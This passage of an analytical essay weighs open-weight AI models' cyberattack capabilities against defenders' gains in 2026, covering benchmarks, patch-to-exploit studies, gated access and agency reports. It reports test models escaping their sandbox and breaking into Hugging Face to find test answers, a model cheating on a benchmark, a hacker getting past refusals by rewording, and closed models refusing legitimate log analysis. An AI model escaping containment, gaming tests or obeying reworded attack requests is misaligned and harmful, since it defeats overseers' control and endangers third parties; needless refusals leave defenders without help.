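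GLM-5.3 did better, completing three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). In one scenario, it gained access to an application and used that access to reach internal services. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026), which supports Z.ai's figures on exploitation. None of these estimates covers Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

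### What the tests leave out

Some omissions make the models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones has no defenders who respond to the attack and no security software to block it. It also doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms. On a real network, a noisy attacker might lose access at step 5 and never reach step 17. The result for Kimi K3 therefore applies best to organisations where nobody monitors the network.

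Models' memory of their training data can also inflate their scores. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, Pogorelec writes. A model that remembers the original program can presumably spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memory distorts the measured gap between open and closed models or only their scores.

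Other omissions make the models look safer. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best results from the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker can give a model better tools, let it run for longer, step in when it gets stuck, or train it further.

In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges to measure how hostile training would affect its cyber skill. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The results are long out of date, but the method is still valuable because it tests what attackers could turn a model into. CAISI, by contrast, tested GLM-5.2 only as released.

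GLM-5.3 shows how much a test of the released version of a model could miss. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got the whole improvement from additional training. So anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the starting point for a model that scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench in August. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, computing power and collection of training exercises, and most would have gained much less, but a well-funded state group might have achieved much of the improvement.

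### What a two-week delay can achieve

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. The weights have been on Hugging Face since August 28, exactly two weeks later, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running the model, which is too much for most home computers, but anyone who can rent a server can run it. The model's page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, though some are surely repeats.

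The two-week delay gave Z.ai's security partners a chance to use the model before attackers had the weights. They benefited to the extent that they found flaws and users installed the fixes in that time, which is quick even for well-run organisations. The delay lengthened the four-month lag behind Mythos Preview by about an eighth. Work on the model's refusals gave little lasting protection, since anyone with the weights can remove them. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

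A delay could do more if it gave the developer time to reconsider the release. Until August 28, Z.ai could have decided to keep the weights private if outside testers had found something alarming, but the main independent results came later. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the release, and named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular and the Japanese institute published their results in October.

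Earlier testing is feasible. The British and American institutes published their joint findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They were preliminary and covered only a few tests. The developer of a model like GLM-5.3 would do better to say beforehand which test results would make it withhold the weights, then wait for such results before setting a release date.

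## Who has gained: attackers, defenders and the race to patch

The argument for open weights as a defensive tool has four premises:

1. Defenders need capable models that do not refuse security work.
2. Closed models refuse that work, or defenders cannot send them the data it involves.
3. Open-weight models are good enough for it.
4. Defenders can act on what they find before attackers do.

A hospital could satisfy the first three conditions and still be breached. If it takes a month to install a fix and an attacker takes a day to exploit the flaw, having the same model as the attacker does not protect it.

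### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of the first three premises. AI agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's servers, collected login credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which also uses language models, flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the agents had done.

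According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the log to leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It took them hours rather than days to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

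The case clearly supports the claim that closed models refuse legitimate work. It only partly supports the need for unrestricted models, because Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code, not one that would write it. It supports the point about sensitive data even less. The company was glad that the attacker's data and the credentials never left its systems, but it had first been willing to send the log to outside services. GLM-5.2 analysed the log well enough, but that is little evidence of how well it would find flaws in carefully defended software.

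Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, with their refusals of cyber tasks reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The attack therefore came from closed models, though not in the form customers get. OpenAI's later technical report states that the safeguards on its public services would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Keeping the models' weights private did not protect Hugging Face from a failure in OpenAI's internal testing.

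Hugging Face's business is open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The more cautious disclosure says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident. The programmer Simon Willison goes further, calling the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming software security.

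OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had been in it in early July, it might not have needed an open-weight model to get around the refusals.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

Defenders' chance of acting first depends largely on the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Attackers find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. For an open-source program such as Firefox, the corrected code is often public before users get the update. Microsoft publishes Windows fixes only in compiled form, which makes the comparison harder but not impossible.

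Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). In that study, done for Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 Windows patches. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, while the typical fix was public for 19 days before users could get it.

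The Firefox half of the study covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would have needed further flaws to take over a computer. In June, the ability to write such exploits was mostly limited to one gated model. Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

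By October an open-weight model could also build working exploits from published patches. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each attack produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The six releases were all the versions current between September 17 and October 26, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

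Linux.org.ru's *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours. There were six releases in 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed two days would on average have had more than four days left to use the exploit, and longer against people who were slow to restart their browsers. Mozilla was already a fast defender by then, having moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

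Epoch spent around $100,000 on a similar attack against Chrome and failed, so a harder target still makes a large difference. The Firefox attacks all relied on one unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found afresh each time. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, so the experiment also helped defenders. Faster updates are not a complete answer, though, because shipping the published fixes sooner would not have removed a flaw that Mozilla did not know about.

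Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page, and then has to use whatever the files contain. That is true, but criminals have long known how to lure people to web pages, and what they lacked was experts who could write the exploit.

Most software stays unpatched longer than Firefox, which updates itself. Xiao and colleagues cite a Microsoft service for managing company computers, through which a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices. Medical devices and industrial controllers may wait months for a maintenance window. For these systems, Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of flaws in the first place, for instance by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors.

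### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Defenders' largest documented gain also comes from Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them, all fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

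An attacker may not have been able to use a highly rated bug on its own, because Firefox has several layers of protection and getting through them usually requires combining flaws. Mozilla also saw Mythos Preview repeatedly try and fail to break out by a route that engineers had closed earlier. The number of fixes therefore overstates the number of attacks prevented, which nobody can count.

This gain came through gated access, so it can't be credited to open weights, but it also doesn't show that only a gated model could have helped. Mozilla built its system with Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, and found many serious flaws before it had Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, later performed about as well as Opus 4.6 in government tests, so a model like it could probably have found some of the same bugs, though fewer.

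Mozilla could also act on what it found. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library at weekends could run the same model, get a list of 50 flaws and have no time to repair them. If the volunteer publishes fixes one by one, each also gives attackers a clue to a flaw that remains in users' copies until they update. For such a project, finding flaws faster might make users less safe for a while, unless the model also writes reliable fixes and somebody checks them.

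### Whom gated access leaves out

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers. Its users include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) objects that large companies depend on open-source projects whose independent maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers may receive a flood of reports from other people's models without having GPT-6 Cyber themselves.

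OpenAI has tried to give more defenders access to its models. Its programme for vetted defenders, *Daybreak*, offers $1 billion in credits, and a related project with the security firm Trail of Bits helps to secure open-source software. Wider access of this kind would answer much of the complaint, because vetted defenders get a stronger model than any open-weight one, without the refusals that stopped Hugging Face, and credits can cover the cost. OpenAI can also close a member's account if they turn out to be an attacker.

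Some of the complaint would remain. Vetting takes time, so vetted access helps in an emergency only if the defender has applied beforehand. It doesn't help a bank that has to keep its code and customer data in-house. Defenders in countries that the US government distrusts may never qualify. Members also depend on a service that someone else can switch off, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed. Admitting more organisations also makes it more likely that an attacker will get in with a stolen account or a false identity.

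These reasons for open weights are narrower than the claim that defenders cannot get help elsewhere, and they don't require the most capable model. A bank checking its own code in private may do well enough with a six-month-old open-weight model, which is already available to every attacker.

Neither arrangement does much for organisations with no security staff. A small clinic will not run GLM-5.3 on a rented server or apply to OpenAI for access. It becomes safer only when its software suppliers find the flaws and deliver fixes that install automatically.

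### What officials report about real attacks

Government agencies agree that AI-assisted attacks increased in late 2026, but they provide little evidence of how much open-weight models contributed. That contribution is hard to measure, partly because the software running an attack is separate from the model it uses. An agentic offensive framework takes a goal from a person, divides it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose the next step. It can work with an open-weight model or a closed one.

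The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, has made the clearest official statement about the models attackers use. It said that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to models through the interface that programmers use. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each.

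It did say that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks give a typical attacker "no new capability", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), but they make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They are also noisy, and so easier to detect. Most of these victims, then, had left known weaknesses open for much longer than the hours that mattered in Epoch's experiment, and cheap automation made it worthwhile for attackers to look for them.

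The rise followed both the release of GLM-5.3's weights on August 28 and the July release of ARTEX, a free framework that attackers quickly adopted, so its timing does not establish the cause. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers do well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Johnson gives DeepSeek's models as an example of what skilled attackers can use. If that is typical, much of the increase did not require the newest open-weight model.

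On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against government, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. It also said that attackers had used the ARTEX framework since August, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The warning gives no number of incidents, and people still direct the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CrowdStrike found that, in one campaign, a China-based group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. These accounts describe what attackers did with ARTEX but do not identify the model that powered it.

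ARTEX illustrates how hard it is to withdraw published code. It disappeared from GitHub, the main website for sharing software, on October 8. A count up to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, but the removal evidently did not stop the tool from spreading.

The best-documented case of a lone criminal involves closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He claimed to be doing authorised testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten requests, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request. Investigators learned this because he had left his files, including his CV, on a server he used for the attacks.

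Cases like this one are easier to find than attacks with open-weight models. A developer such as Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, and careful attackers may choose open ones for that reason. Victims often cannot identify the model. Hugging Face had a full log of the attack but did not know which model was behind it until OpenAI came forward. The small number of attacks traced to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

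In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions, said many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". He thought most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at a much larger scale. Baker was speaking before GLM-5.3 and the autumn's attacks, and the frameworks have since taken over some of the work that required skill.

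### What Saxe, Uren and Brockman conclude

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the main advantage of open weights for an attacker is privacy. Someone who attacks through a closed model leaves a record of their methods and targets with its developer. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from using AI seriously until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately. He expects an underground business in hosting such models. He wants the best closed models to reach defenders and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers also get access, and he does not ask for limits on open releases.

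The hacker in Uren's account did not seem to worry about leaving records. Monitoring probably deters careful groups more than careless individuals. Careful groups, including state-backed ones, can do the most damage, so Saxe may still be right about where open weights matter most.

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, considers keeping dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" because open-weight models are already useful to skilled attackers and are improving quickly. He argues that stronger refusals on closed models would not help much, because a criminal's request differs from a professional's only in the user's intention. He therefore thinks governments should put their effort into securing their own and companies' systems.

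OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead concludes from the same trend that there is a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders have stronger models than attackers, and that they should use it to fix as much as possible. OpenAI restricts its most capable cyber models to vetted users to preserve that lead. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that the company is also training models to write more secure code and to prove mathematically that software is safe. OpenAI sells the models that Brockman wants defenders to use, but Mozilla's experience supports him. Mozilla shipped its 271 fixes from Mythos Preview four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

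Even if Uren is right that attackers will eventually get these models, those four months were valuable to Firefox users. They were much less useful to a project that had no access to Mythos Preview and nobody to write the fixes. On October 21, eight days before Epoch published its Firefox results, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said there was still time before advanced offensive skills "become widely available".
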